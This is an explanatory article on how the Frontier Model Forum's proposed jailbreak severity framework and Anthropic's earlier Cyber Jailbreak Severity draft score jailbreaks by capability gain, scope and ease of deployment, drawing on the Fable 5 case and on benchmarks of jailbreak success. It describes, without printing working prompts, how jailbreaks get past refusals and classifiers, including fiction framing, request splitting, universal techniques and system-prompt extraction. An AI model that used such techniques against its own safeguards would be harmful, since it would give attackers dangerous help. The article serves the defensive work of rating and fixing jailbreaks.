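# How the Frontier Model Forum's jailbreak severity framework scores a jailbreak

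## What the framework rates and where it came from

The Frontier Model Forum's jailbreak severity framework rates how dangerous a jailbreak is. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. The Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, proposed the framework in November 2026. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, an article for the technology site Tom's Hardware, gives its three factors as capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. A jailbreak is more serious the more it adds to what an attacker could already do, the wider the range of harmful tasks it works on, and the less effort it takes to use.

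The framework follows a pattern from software security. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is an open standard for rating the severity of software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. An analyst grades the flaw on a fixed set of properties, such as how an attacker reaches it and what damage it allows, and a published formula turns those grades into one number.

### Jailbreaks and the safeguards they get past

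Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for ransomware. But whether a model refuses often depends on how the request is presented, so a user may still get the answer by framing the request as fiction or splitting it into parts that each look harmless.

Refusal training is only one of the safeguards that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Anthropic also uses safety classifiers with its Claude Fable 5 model. These are separate AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. The company also restricts access to some capabilities and monitors use offline. A jailbreak may therefore have to get past several safeguards. A classifier can still block a prompt that gets past the refusal training, and monitoring may later detect a prompt that gets past both.

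A jailbreak can only unblock what a safeguard blocks, so its severity depends a good deal on which requests the classifier blocks. For Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It prohibits work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power supply. It also blocks "high-risk dual use", which includes breaking into systems and developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), although professional security testers do these things with their clients' permission. "Low-risk dual use" covers scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools or models can already find. Debugging, patching and similar tasks count as benign.

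Anthropic intends to let benign requests through, along with many low-risk ones, but its classifiers block a fair number of both. The company calls this range of blocked requests the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to pass, which produces false alarms but gives more confidence that dangerous requests are blocked. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

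### Why a count of jailbreaks says little about danger

Suppose one person gets Fable 5 to list the public services on a company's network, and another gets it to write a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw. If the classifiers would normally have blocked both requests, both people have jailbroken the model. A tally would count the two jailbreaks equally, even though ordinary scanning tools produce the list in minutes and the exploit might give an attacker access to thousands of machines.

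The number of reported jailbreaks is an even poorer guide to danger when a developer keeps a wide safety margin. Every harmless request that a classifier blocks is a chance for someone to find a wording that gets through, so a developer that becomes more cautious may see the count rise while the danger stays the same. Some of what people call jailbreaking also carries no cybersecurity risk. Anthropic gives the example of a trick that makes Claude reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation starts, which the company itself publishes.

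Success rates are better than raw counts, but they also don't measure how much a successful jailbreak helps an attacker. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 the figure was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt were independent and had the same chance of success, which is a simplification, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 tries on Astra and about 12 on Gemini. That is a real difference in how well the safeguards hold, but it doesn't show how much more the answer would help the attacker than a chemistry textbook would.

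A rate also doesn't distinguish a lucky prompt from a method. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing safeguards with the leading developers, Davies concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work on most or all harmful requests in a domain. Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that someone can reuse throughout a harmful project requiring many exchanges with the model, and contrasts it with a one-off toxic remark. Davies also reports a 100% success rate across frontier models, even though better safeguards had made the attacks much harder. If a determined tester can jailbreak every model, a yes-or-no verdict is the same for all of them and doesn't help a developer decide where to focus effort.

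One alternative is to measure how much an attack costs. In July 2026 the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI did this for four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says the aim was to find, under identical conditions, what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each model reliably into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. This cost is close to what the November framework calls ease of deployment. But the leaderboard ranks models, and a developer with a dozen open reports about one model needs to rank the jailbreaks.

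### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit that focuses on significant risks to public safety and national security. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the announcements in the Forum's *Publications*. In August 2026, however, the Forum's home page named only the four founders, so it is not certain that Amazon and Meta are still members.

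The Forum's mandates are to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance research, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. It is not a regulator, and most of what it issues is advice in the form of short briefs, technical reports and comments to US agencies. Its *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), for example, describes the safeguards that member companies use or are researching, and their known limitations. The report covers three areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyber attacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour, such as an AI system that improves itself.

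A severity scale is especially useful for the information-sharing mandate. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's member companies signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives jailbreaks as an example of these vulnerabilities. A company that receives a jailbreak report from a competitor has to decide how fast to act on it. Without a common scale, it must either redo the assessment or rely on the sender's description of how serious the jailbreak is.

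### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 after a reported jailbreak, which led to the model's suspension. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic announced the same day that it was redeploying the model. During those 18 days, much depended on how serious the jailbreak was, but the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to measure that.

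In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave calls the finding an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak". "Narrow" is already a judgement about severity. If it is right, the technique worked on few tasks, and a scale that weighs scope would rate it below a universal jailbreak with the same capability gain. It could still be grave if those few tasks were harmful enough. A shared scale would have given officials and the company the same questions to answer, though it would not have settled whether the controls were justified.

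Outside testers already knew about this problem. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. He reports that the experience is uneven despite this role, because the labs listen but dispute how severe the findings are and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

Borrowing from CVSS was not new either. 0din's *Jailbreak Evaluation* had already proposed a scoring method for jailbreaks that was explicitly inspired by CVSS. One of its dimensions is the "blast radius", the number of models and vendors that a technique affects, so a tactic that breaks ten models scores higher than one that breaks a single model. The June episode was new in that it involved a government.

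Anthropic responded by drafting its own scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It worked on the draft with its partners in Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity collaboration whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale's stated purpose was to let developers and governments discuss each jailbreak's risks "in consistent terms".

Accounts of the draft's date differ by a few days, apparently because there were two posts. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) places the proposal for a common framework in the redeployment announcement of 30 June. The detailed draft is in a separate post, in which Anthropic refers to that announcement as an earlier one. Mitchell's *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (2026) reported the draft as published on 3 July, so it was out by then at the latest.

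The Anthropic draft covers only cybersecurity. It sorts jailbreaks into five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), based on four scores. Anthropic called it an early draft, asked for criticism, and opened a programme on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic also said it was working with its partners to turn the draft into a practical standard the industry could agree on.

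### The November framework beside the Anthropic draft

The Forum's framework followed four months later. Ferreira reported it on 10 November 2026, so it was released that day or shortly before, and described it as a proposal in the style of CVSS. As a proposal, it does not oblige Anthropic, OpenAI or any other member to score its jailbreaks, publish the scores or fix anything by a certain date.

It is less clear which harms the framework covers. Ferreira's headline refers to AI jailbreaks in general, but a headline would probably omit a restriction to cyber attacks anyway. The Forum's wider work suggests broad coverage, since it deals with chemical and biological weapons as much as with hacking, while the Anthropic draft suggests a narrower scope. The difference matters because a cyber scale can compare an attacker's gain with what scanners and public exploit collections already provide,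 and there is no such ready baseline for someone who wants to grow a pathogen. Until the scope is clear, it is safest not to assume that the framework extends beyond cyber attacks.

The factors are closely matched, as the table shows. The pairing is based on their names and Anthropic's definitions, and the Forum has not announced it.

| November framework, as Ferreira reports it | Anthropic draft | What the draft's axis measures |
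|---|---|---|
| Capability gains | Capability gain, or uplift | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools |
| Scope | Breadth of capability gain, or universality | How many distinct offensive tasks the same technique works on |
| Ease of deployment | Ease of weaponization | How much human effort turns the jailbreak into a running attack |
| No separate factor | Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique in the first place |

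Discoverability is the only factor in Anthropic's draft without a separate counterpart in the Forum's framework. The Forum may have dropped it or folded it into ease of deployment, since a technique that anyone can look up is in one sense easier to deploy than a secret one. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that needs no skill to use but is known to only one trustworthy researcher scores high for ease of weaponization and zero for discoverability. With a single factor for ease, a rater has to balance those two facts or ignore one of them.

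"Scope" can also mean more than one thing. Anthropic counts the tasks, targets and attack types that a technique works on, while 0din's blast radius is a count of models and vendors. Counting tasks is natural for a company with one product to protect, but the number of models could matter just as much to a body whose members run competing models, because a jailbreak that works on all of them calls for a joint response.

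The November framework probably descends from the Anthropic draft, though this is an inference from good circumstantial evidence. Anthropic helped found the Forum, as did the Glasswing partners Google and Microsoft, and Amazon joined later. Anthropic had said in the summer that it wanted its draft to lead to an industry standard, and three of the draft's four axes closely match the Forum's factors. But the resemblance could have arisen without copying. Anyone adapting CVSS to jailbreaks will probably ask how much harm a technique allows, how widely it works and how hard it is to use, and 0din had been asking about breadth before Anthropic did.

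Ferreira's report is the source for the three factors, the similarity to CVSS and the framework's status as a proposal. The exact definitions, point values, level names and rule for combining the scores come from the Anthropic draft. They show in detail how a scale of this kind can work, but they are Anthropic's choices from the summer of 2026, and the Forum may have kept, changed or dropped them.

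## Capability gain: what the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools

Ferreira lists capability gains first among the November framework's three factors. The definition and scoring steps below are those of the Anthropic draft.

The Frontier Model Forum had already worked with a related idea in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which explains how developers set "enabling capability thresholds", the levels of ability at which a model could enable serious harm unless its developer adds safeguards. Capability gain applies to one jailbreak rather than a whole model, but the two are connected because jailbreaking a model above the threshold may release the ability that the added safeguards were holding back. The Forum acknowledges that these thresholds are hard to set and test for cyber attacks, and anyone who scores capability gain faces much the same difficulty.

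In the Anthropic draft, capability gain is in effect how much more an attacker can do after one successful jailbreak than they could already do with existing tools and information. Two jailbreaks that produce the same exploit can therefore get different scores if one was discovered before any free tool could write that exploit and the other was discovered afterwards.

Scores run from 0 to 4. Anthropic gives a 4 to a jailbreak that produces output at the level of a domain expert or significantly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused. A 0 ends the scoring, and the finding counts as informational (CJS-0) however easy the technique is to use.

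A rater has to set the baseline, check what the jailbroken model produces, give the same task to other models and tools, and judge what kind of attacker would benefit.

### Choosing the baseline

The baseline is everything the attacker could use without the jailbreak. For cybersecurity, Anthropic mentions scanners, which check systems for known flaws; fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until something breaks; public exploit frameworks, which are collections of ready-made attack code; and "comparable publicly deployed resources".

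Other AI models also count as existing tools. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the 30 June post that first outlined the scale, listed "other, weaker AI models" among the widely available tools. The detailed draft omits that phrase, but its main worked example still depends on whether any other "tool or model" could do the job, so the policy has probably not changed.

A tool belongs in the baseline only if attackers can get hold of it. Claude Mythos 5 is therefore excluded, because Anthropic released it only to a small number of trusted partners and an ordinary attacker cannot use it. Mythos 5 shares its underlying model with Fable 5 and has fewer safeguards, so it can do almost anything that a jailbroken Fable 5 can. If it were included in the baseline, no jailbreak of Fable 5 would score above zero. It is more useful as an upper limit on the capability that a Fable 5 jailbreak could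 release. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A jailbreak that released all of that ability would presumably score a 4.

Anthropic uses a similar comparison to decide what its classifiers should block. They are meant to stop "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, which covers flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. When many models can find a flaw, Anthropic considers it beneficial to let Fable 5 find and fix it, because defenders gain more than attackers from knowing about the flaw. If the classifiers followed this policy perfectly, any jailbreak that unblocked vulnerability finding would add something to the baseline. Jailbreaks with no gain are possible largely because the classifiers also block requests that other tools could satisfy, as a safety margin.

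### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library for Java programs. An attacker who got a vulnerable server to log a specially written line of text could make the server fetch and run the attacker's code. The flaw became public in December 2021 and affected an enormous number of products.

Anthropic imagines a jailbroken AI model finding the Log4Shell flaw in three scenarios. Two are set in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could find it. The jailbreak is severe in both because it gives an attacker an unknown way into a vast number of systems. In the third, a jailbroken present-day model finds the same flaw. The severity level changes "because the baseline moved", since the flaw is now public and every scanner detects it. The capability gain is therefore zero, and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

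A capability-gain score needs a date and a record of which tools the jailbreak was compared with, because a score of 4 may be badly out of date a year later.

The example is also simpler than most real cases will be, because it compares a time when no tool could find the flaw with a time when every tool can. Just after a flaw becomes public, some scanners detect it and others don't, and attackers may be working from a partial description. A rater scoring the jailbreak then would have to decide how many attackers had a good enough tool, and Anthropic's example is little help with that because it covers only the two extremes.

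The zero means only that the jailbroken model adds nothing to the search for the Log4Shell flaw. An attacker can still use the flaw against any server whose owner never installed the fix. Breaking into such a server is a separate task with its own baseline, which includes all the attack code that people have published since 2021.

### Checking what the jailbroken model produces

A jailbreak may produce many outputs of which only some work. Anthropic lowers the jailbreak's score if the attacker needs expertise to tell which, because the attacker is then still doing expert work that the model was meant to take over.

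A jailbreak might get a model to list 20 suspected flaws in a program, of which two are real. An expert can test all 20 and discard the false ones, which may still be quicker than starting from nothing, but a novice can't tell which two are real. The penalty for errors should be smaller when outputs are easy to check. Anyone with a spare machine can run an exploit to see if it works, so an attacker can tolerate a model that fails nine times out of ten, at least if each attempt is cheap.

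Anthropic makes an exception for rare but very serious results. If an unreliable technique finds a new critical flaw in widely used software, raters may raise the jailbreak's overall severity level, although its capability-gain score stays low.

Researchers have found that the jailbreak itself can make answers worse. This is hard to study with truly dangerous questions, because few people can say whether a set of weapon instructions is correct and nobody should try them out. Nikolić, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round the problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of its normal performance that a model loses:

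jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy

A model that gets 90% of the questions right normally and 45% when jailbroken has a tax of one half. The researchers tried eight jailbreak methods on five sets of questions and found a consistent loss of quality. All the methods got past the refusals on mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. Souly, Lu, Bowen and colleagues (2024) had already found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that methods that got past a model's safety training also tended to make it less capable.

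These results are a good reason not to assume that a jailbroken model's answers are useful, but they don't justify assuming that a new jailbreak of a new model is mostly harmless. The 92% is the worst case, and an attacker who can choose among methods will choose one that degrades the answers less. The models tested were also much weaker than those on the market in late 2026, and a stronger model may handle a convoluted prompt better.

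A rater can measure how much ability the model loses under a particular jailbreak, for example by giving it permitted security tasks about as hard as the forbidden ones, with and without the jailbreak wording. If the scores barely differ, the jailbreak probably gives the attacker the model's full ability, but if they drop sharply with the jailbreak wording, the attacker is getting a much weaker model.

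The next step is to give the same task to other models and tools. Each should get the same target and a similar amount of time and money. If the jailbroken model gets 50 attempts and each alternative gets one, the jailbreak will seem to add more capability than it does. Counting an alternative as equal because it succeeded once in 100 tries, when the jailbroken model succeeds every time, would understate what the jailbreak adds.

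### Experts and novices

Anthropic also scores a jailbreak higher if its help is useful to cybersecurity experts than if it is useful only to novices in the field. Skill at prompting AI models counts under ease of weaponization instead.

The framework probably favours experts because they already have textbook knowledge and the standard tools, so a jailbroken model that speeds up their work is probably adding something that was not available before. A novice may learn a great deal from the same model, but a textbook or a free course could have taught it just as well. Experts can also attack harder targets.

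Tests on a model alone can only partly show who gains from it and by how much. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief on safety evaluations in biology names benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, as one common way to evaluate a model itself. A model can do very well on a benchmark and still be of little use to someone who doesn't understand its answers or can't carry them out. To measure the gain directly, researchers have to give some people the model, withhold it from others and compare the results.

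*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to the two groups and gave them tasks in a real laboratory. Together the tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core of the process, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant.

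The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. None of these differences was statistically significant either. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial is therefore consistent with a modest benefit or with none. Because so few people finished the whole process, the trial was unlikely to detect any effect on completion unless it was very large.

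The trial's design suits a capability-gain question because the internet group is the baseline. Its results are less useful for scoring jailbreaks in late 2026, because the researchers studied AI help in general and used models from mid-2025, which are old for this field. Laboratory work also depends on steady hands and practice, which a chatbot can't supply. In a cyber attack, the model can do much of the work itself by writing and running the code, so a novice may gain far more there than in a laboratory.

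Trials like this are also far too slow for handling jailbreak reports, because a developer can't recruit 150 volunteers and wait months to score each one. Usually, a few experts will set the score by estimating how much time the output would save them, with tests on other models as supporting evidence. This is reasonable, but experts may misjudge what would help a beginner, and two of them may well disagree about the same exploit.

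### The Fable 5 finding

The finding that led to the export controls of June 2026 illustrates the comparison with a real jailbreak. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic gave the same work to other models. It reports that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic tested at least eight models, and all of them could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

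On this evidence, the outputs in the report added little or nothing to what an attacker could already get, so the capability gain would be at or near zero. The exploit seems to have added the least, because a small model could also produce it. Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk and much ordinary vulnerability finding as low-risk, but a request in a high-risk category can still give an attacker nothing new.

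When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the redeployed system sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws. A user who failed to jailbreak Fable 5 might therefore have got a similar answer anyway, unless Opus 4.8 refused.

The evidence has gaps. Anthropic ran the comparison on its own product when it had a strong interest in a low score. It reports that researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards and found them extremely strong, but it does not report that they repeated the comparison with other models. Resilient Cyber points out that a framework run by the companies whose models it rates will have a credibility problem, as would a vulnerability scoring system run by software vendors. This could matter a good deal in the choice of baseline, because a developer that looks hard enough can often find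 a rival tool to compare against.

Anthropic's announcement also leaves out how many attempts the other models needed, and whether they answered a plain request or had to be jailbroken too. If GPT-5.5 answered a plain request, the jailbreak of Fable 5 added nothing. If GPT-5.5 also had to be jailbroken, the attacker's existing tool was another model with broken safeguards, which is a weaker reason to say the Fable 5 jailbreak added nothing.

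The outputs in Amazon's report show the least that the technique could do. The same wording might have worked on a much harder problem that no other model could solve, and testing rival models on the original examples would not reveal this. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5 and gave access only to routine defensive work. A low score depends on this claim, which takes more effort to check than the examples do, because the rater has to try the technique on harder tasks to find where it stops working.

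### Where the comparison can mislead

Public models keep improving, so the baseline for comparison soon goes out of date. A jailbreak that scored 4 in January may deserve a 1 by June, and a developer that never updates the score will keep giving it attention that should go to newer findings. Anthropic addresses this with the Log4Shell example, in which the rater always compares against the tools available at the time of assessment. That solves the problem only if somebody reassesses the old findings, and the draft has no schedule for doing so.

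The preference for experts is harder to defend as a general rule, because a small gain for many novices can produce more successful attacks than a large gain for a few experts. In an invented example, a jailbreak that raises the chance of a successful attack from 40% to 60% for each of ten experts adds two successful attacks on average. One that raises the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% for each of 10,000 novices adds ten.

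One answer is that the attacks are not equally harmful. In this example, the experts' jailbreak is still worse if each of their attacks does more than five times as much damage as a novice's, which is quite plausible if the experts attack a power grid and the novices deface websites. The draft also partly accounts for the number of potential attackers, because a technique that is easy to find and use scores higher on the other axes. But a low score for capability gain still reduces the total. Ransomware is a difficult case for this scoring, because a beginner with a working copy can shut down a hospital even if the code would teach an expert nothing.

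The most serious objection is to baselines that include other unsafe models. The subtitle of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". If one company releases a powerful model with poor safeguards, attackers can use it, and a strict comparison with that baseline would then give low severity scores to similar jailbreaks of every other company's model.

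The scoring can even become circular. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and someone jailbreaks both into writing the same exploit. Each company scores its jailbreak as zero because the other's model can also write the exploit. Each is right that fixing only its own model would achieve little. But the zero scores give neither company a reason to fix its model, even though fixing both would take the exploit away from attackers altogether.

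The problem can also develop gradually over several releases. Suppose attackers succeed at a difficult task 10% of the time, and each new model, once jailbroken, adds five percentage points and then becomes part of the baseline. After six releases, attackers succeed 40% of the time, but a rater could have scored every jailbreak as minor because each added only five points.

Still, capability gain measures what one jailbreak changes, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether a particular fix will reduce harm. If an attacker can switch to another model in five minutes, the fix may do little except block more legitimate users. Judging whether AI models as a group have become too dangerous requires a different measure, such as the Forum's capability thresholds for whole models. Anthropic's handling of the Fable 5 finding also avoids the worst form of the problem, since it relied on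 less capable models rather than on an equally powerful rival with weak safeguards.

Even so, the circular case seems to need its own rule, and neither Anthropic's June outline nor its July draft has one. A sensible rule would distinguish between tools that nobody can withdraw and tools that somebody could still fix. An AI model whose weights are free to download will stay available whatever its developer does, so it belongs in the baseline. A rival's online service is different because the rival could still block the same technique. The Forum's member companies already share information about vulnerabilities, and they could agree not to count one another's unfixed jailbreaks as existing tools.

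Resilient Cyber criticises Anthropic's criteria for leaving out what the jailbroken model can reach. The same technique is a much smaller problem in a customer-service chatbot than in a model that can act on its own inside a company's live systems. In the second case, the attacker may gain access to those systems as well as knowledge, and testing whether Haiku 4.5 can write the same code would not detect that access. Resilient Cyber leaves it to the organisations that deploy the models to adjust for this, as CVSS users are supposed to do for software flaws, but predicts from experience with CVSS that most won't.

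## Scope: how many harmful tasks one technique unlocks

Scope, the second factor Ferreira lists, is the range of harmful tasks on which a single jailbreak technique works. The scoring rules below come from the breadth axis in the Anthropic draft.

Anthropic scores breadth by counting the distinct targets, tasks or attack types on which the same technique works. A target could be a particular program, and a task could be writing an exploit or moving from one computer to another inside a network. One attack type is SQL injection, in which the attacker enters database commands in an ordinary input field. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0, and a universal jailbreak scores highest.

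Scoring stops if a jailbreak gets a 0 for capability gain, but it continues after a 0 for breadth. A jailbreak that produces only one expert-level exploit can still earn points on the other three axes.

The technique that Amazon's researchers used on Fable 5 found several vulnerabilities, so it would probably have avoided the automatic 0 for breadth. But Anthropic's comparison with other models suggests that the technique's capability gain was zero, in which case a higher breadth score would not have changed its rating.

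### Why scope has its own score

A jailbreak can be strong on one of these factors and weak on the other. Suppose one technique gets a model to write an exploit that only a few specialists could have written, but fails on every other request. A second gets help with phishing, malware, exploits and log tampering, but that help is only slightly better than what free tools offer. If a rater gave each jailbreak a single score for helpfulness, the two might score the same, and a developer couldn't tell from the scores how they differed.

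The developer would probably want to respond differently to each technique, too. Retraining a classifier on one kind of request may stop the first. The second suggests a weakness shared by all the safeguards, and that weakness is likely to take longer to fix.

Anthropic gives two reasons why breadth adds to the harm. First, with a technique that generalises, an attacker can hit many targets or repeat an attack at scale without having to find a new technique each time. Second, many attacks have several steps, and a broader technique is more likely to cover all of them.

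### Attacks that need several steps

To extort money from a company, an attacker may need to find a flaw, write an exploit for it, gain administrator rights, spread to other machines and encrypt the data. Davies has this sort of long project in mind when discussing universal jailbreaks. If the model refuses to help with one essential step, the attack may stall.

Suppose an attack needs the model's help with n steps, and the technique works on each step with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it covers all of them is p multiplied by itself n times:

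P(all steps covered) = pⁿ

| Chance of success on each step | All of 5 steps | All of 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

For a ten-step attack, a technique that works 99% of the time is about eight times as likely to work on all ten steps as one that works 80% of the time.

Only the steps that require the jailbroken model count towards n. If the attacker can do two of the five steps with free tools, n falls to three, and the technique with an 80% success rate works on all three remaining steps 51% of the time.

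The assumption of independence is doubtful, because the same technique faces much the same safeguards at every step. If it gets past them once, it will probably do so again. In the extreme case, the steps all succeed or all fail together, so the chance of covering every step is p, the same as for a single step. At 50% per step, the chance of covering five steps is then 50%, compared with 3% if the steps are independent.

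Real cases probably fall somewhere in between. For example, a technique might work on 90% of steps in half of all conversations and 10% in the other half, perhaps because the safeguards react to something early on. Its average success rate is still 50%, but an attacker who carries out all five steps in one conversation succeeds about 30% of the time. When successes cluster like this, the simple formula understates the danger of the technique.

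Uneven success across kinds of task has the opposite effect. Suppose a technique works 95% of the time on four steps and 20% of the time on the fifth. The average is 80%, but if the steps are independent, the chance of covering all five is 16%, compared with 33% if the technique worked 80% of the time on every step. If it never works on the fifth step, the chance is zero, and the attacker has to find another way to do that part. An average success rate therefore isn't enough to tell whether a technique will work for every step of an attack.

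### How testers can measure scope

The tester first chooses one technique, then changes only the harmful request between trials. If the tester rewrites the whole prompt for every request, a high success rate may reflect skill at rewriting more than the breadth of any one technique.

The tester next needs a varied set of harmful requests, preferably ones that nobody used while developing the technique. The tester should also send each request without the jailbreak, because requests that the model would have answered anyway don't count toward the technique's scope.

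The choice of test requests can greatly affect how broadly a technique appears to work. A technique could do badly on a test made up mostly of requests for insults and hate speech and still work on every request about breaking into a power company. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark for safeguards against misuse that threatens national security and public safety, criticises earlier benchmarks for often giving too little space to national security topics.

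Each category also needs enough requests. If a technique fails on all 28 requests in a category, its true success rate there could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. If it failed on all 599 of 599 requests, the upper limit would be about 0.5%.

Finally, the tester reports success separately for each category. An overall success rate of 20% could mean that a technique works on a fifth of the requests in each of ten categories, or on every request in two categories and none in the other eight. The first technique covers more categories but is less reliable within them. Gray Swan also separates categories, with different benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse. Gemini 4 Neon's biological figure is 6.2%, close to its 5.7% for chemical weapons, so averaging the two would lose little information.

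### Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, category by category

An average leaves out much more in a study by Franco (2026), *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. The original June 2026 version covered Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and a later version adds Fable 5.1. Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used automated attacks to test the models on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and 55 subcategories. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, rated the answer as harmful.

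The table gives success rates for the two types of attack that Franco ran in full against all three models.

| Model | All ten categories | Cybersecurity | Child safety | A weak subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.76% | 9.24% | 10.78% | Phishing and ransomware, 26.7% |
| Fable 5 | 2.72% | 0.28% | 5.15% | Misinformation, 21.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.19% | 1.17% | 5.02% | Psychological manipulation, 45.6% |

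Fable 5.1 is the easiest of the three models to jailbreak by overall average. But in cybersecurity, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded about eight times as often as attacks on Fable 5.1, so a company worried about hacking would pick the wrong model if it looked only at the average. The category figures also hide large differences between tasks. When the task was exploit development, attacks succeeded on 21.9% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and on none against either Fable model.

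These rates measure how well a model resists a whole type of attack, and both types tailor the prompt to each request, so the rates don't measure the scope of one technique. Franco also tried six fixed templates on every request against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which comes much closer to measuring scope. Out of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 17 against Fable 5. Even if one template produced all 80 successes, it worked on only about 1% of the requests, so none of the six was close to universal.

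Other fixed techniques do far better on other models. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that one fixed technique raised the model's rate of harmful help across chemical, biological and cyber requests from 0.3% to as much as 99.4%. Universal jailbreaks are therefore already a problem for some models, although Fable 5 held up in the July tests for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

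Franco's percentages depend partly on how many of the five judges had to agree. The rate for Opus 4.8 would have been 10.39% if one vote were enough and 1.37% if all five were required. Fable 5 was the most robust model under every voting rule, so that finding is fairly secure. The comparison with Fable 5.1 is weaker because Franco used a different AI system to attack it. The tests also left out the monitoring and output filters that a deployed product may have, which would lower the real success rates.

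Fable 5 also returned an empty answer to 44% of the prompts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. When Franco counted only the prompts that got an answer, the stronger of the two types of attack succeeded roughly 10% of the time on both models. An attacker gains nothing from an empty answer, so it is right to count it as a failure. But if Anthropic made Fable 5 return fewer empty answers, the same attacks might well succeed on more prompts.

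### What counts as a distinct task

Breadth is a count, but Anthropic's definition does not specify what to count. Anthropic's list of blocked uses puts ransomware under destructive attacks and phishing that installs malware under malware delivery, while Franco puts ransomware and phishing in the same subcategory. A technique that unlocks both covers two kinds of task on Anthropic's list and one on Franco's, so a rater could change the score by choosing a finer or coarser list.

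Counting the stages of an attack that a jailbreak helps with might be better than counting topics. Twenty kinds of phishing email help with only one stage, while five requests that take an attacker from the first break-in to the stolen data cover a complete attack. Counting stages would fit Anthropic's argument about multi-step attacks, although it would miss some of the value of reusing a technique on many targets.

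Log4Shell was a single vulnerability, so a jailbreak that could find only that flaw would score 0 for breadth, however many systems the flaw exposed. Raters could still raise the overall severity level, because Anthropic's exception for new critical flaws in widely used software also covers narrow techniques. The breadth score would stay at 0, which makes sense if breadth describes the technique rather than the flaw it finds.

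The framework also leaves unclear whether a task should count when the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools. The axis's full name, "breadth of capability gain", suggests that it shouldn't, but the definition refers only to the tasks on which the technique works. If a technique unblocks 30 tasks and free software can already do 29 of them, the two readings give scores at opposite ends of the scale. Counting only the tasks where the jailbreak adds something seems better, because otherwise a developer with a wide safety margin would get high breadth scores for jailbreaks that mostly unblock harmless work. However, this would require comparing every task with existing tools, which is a lot of work for one report.

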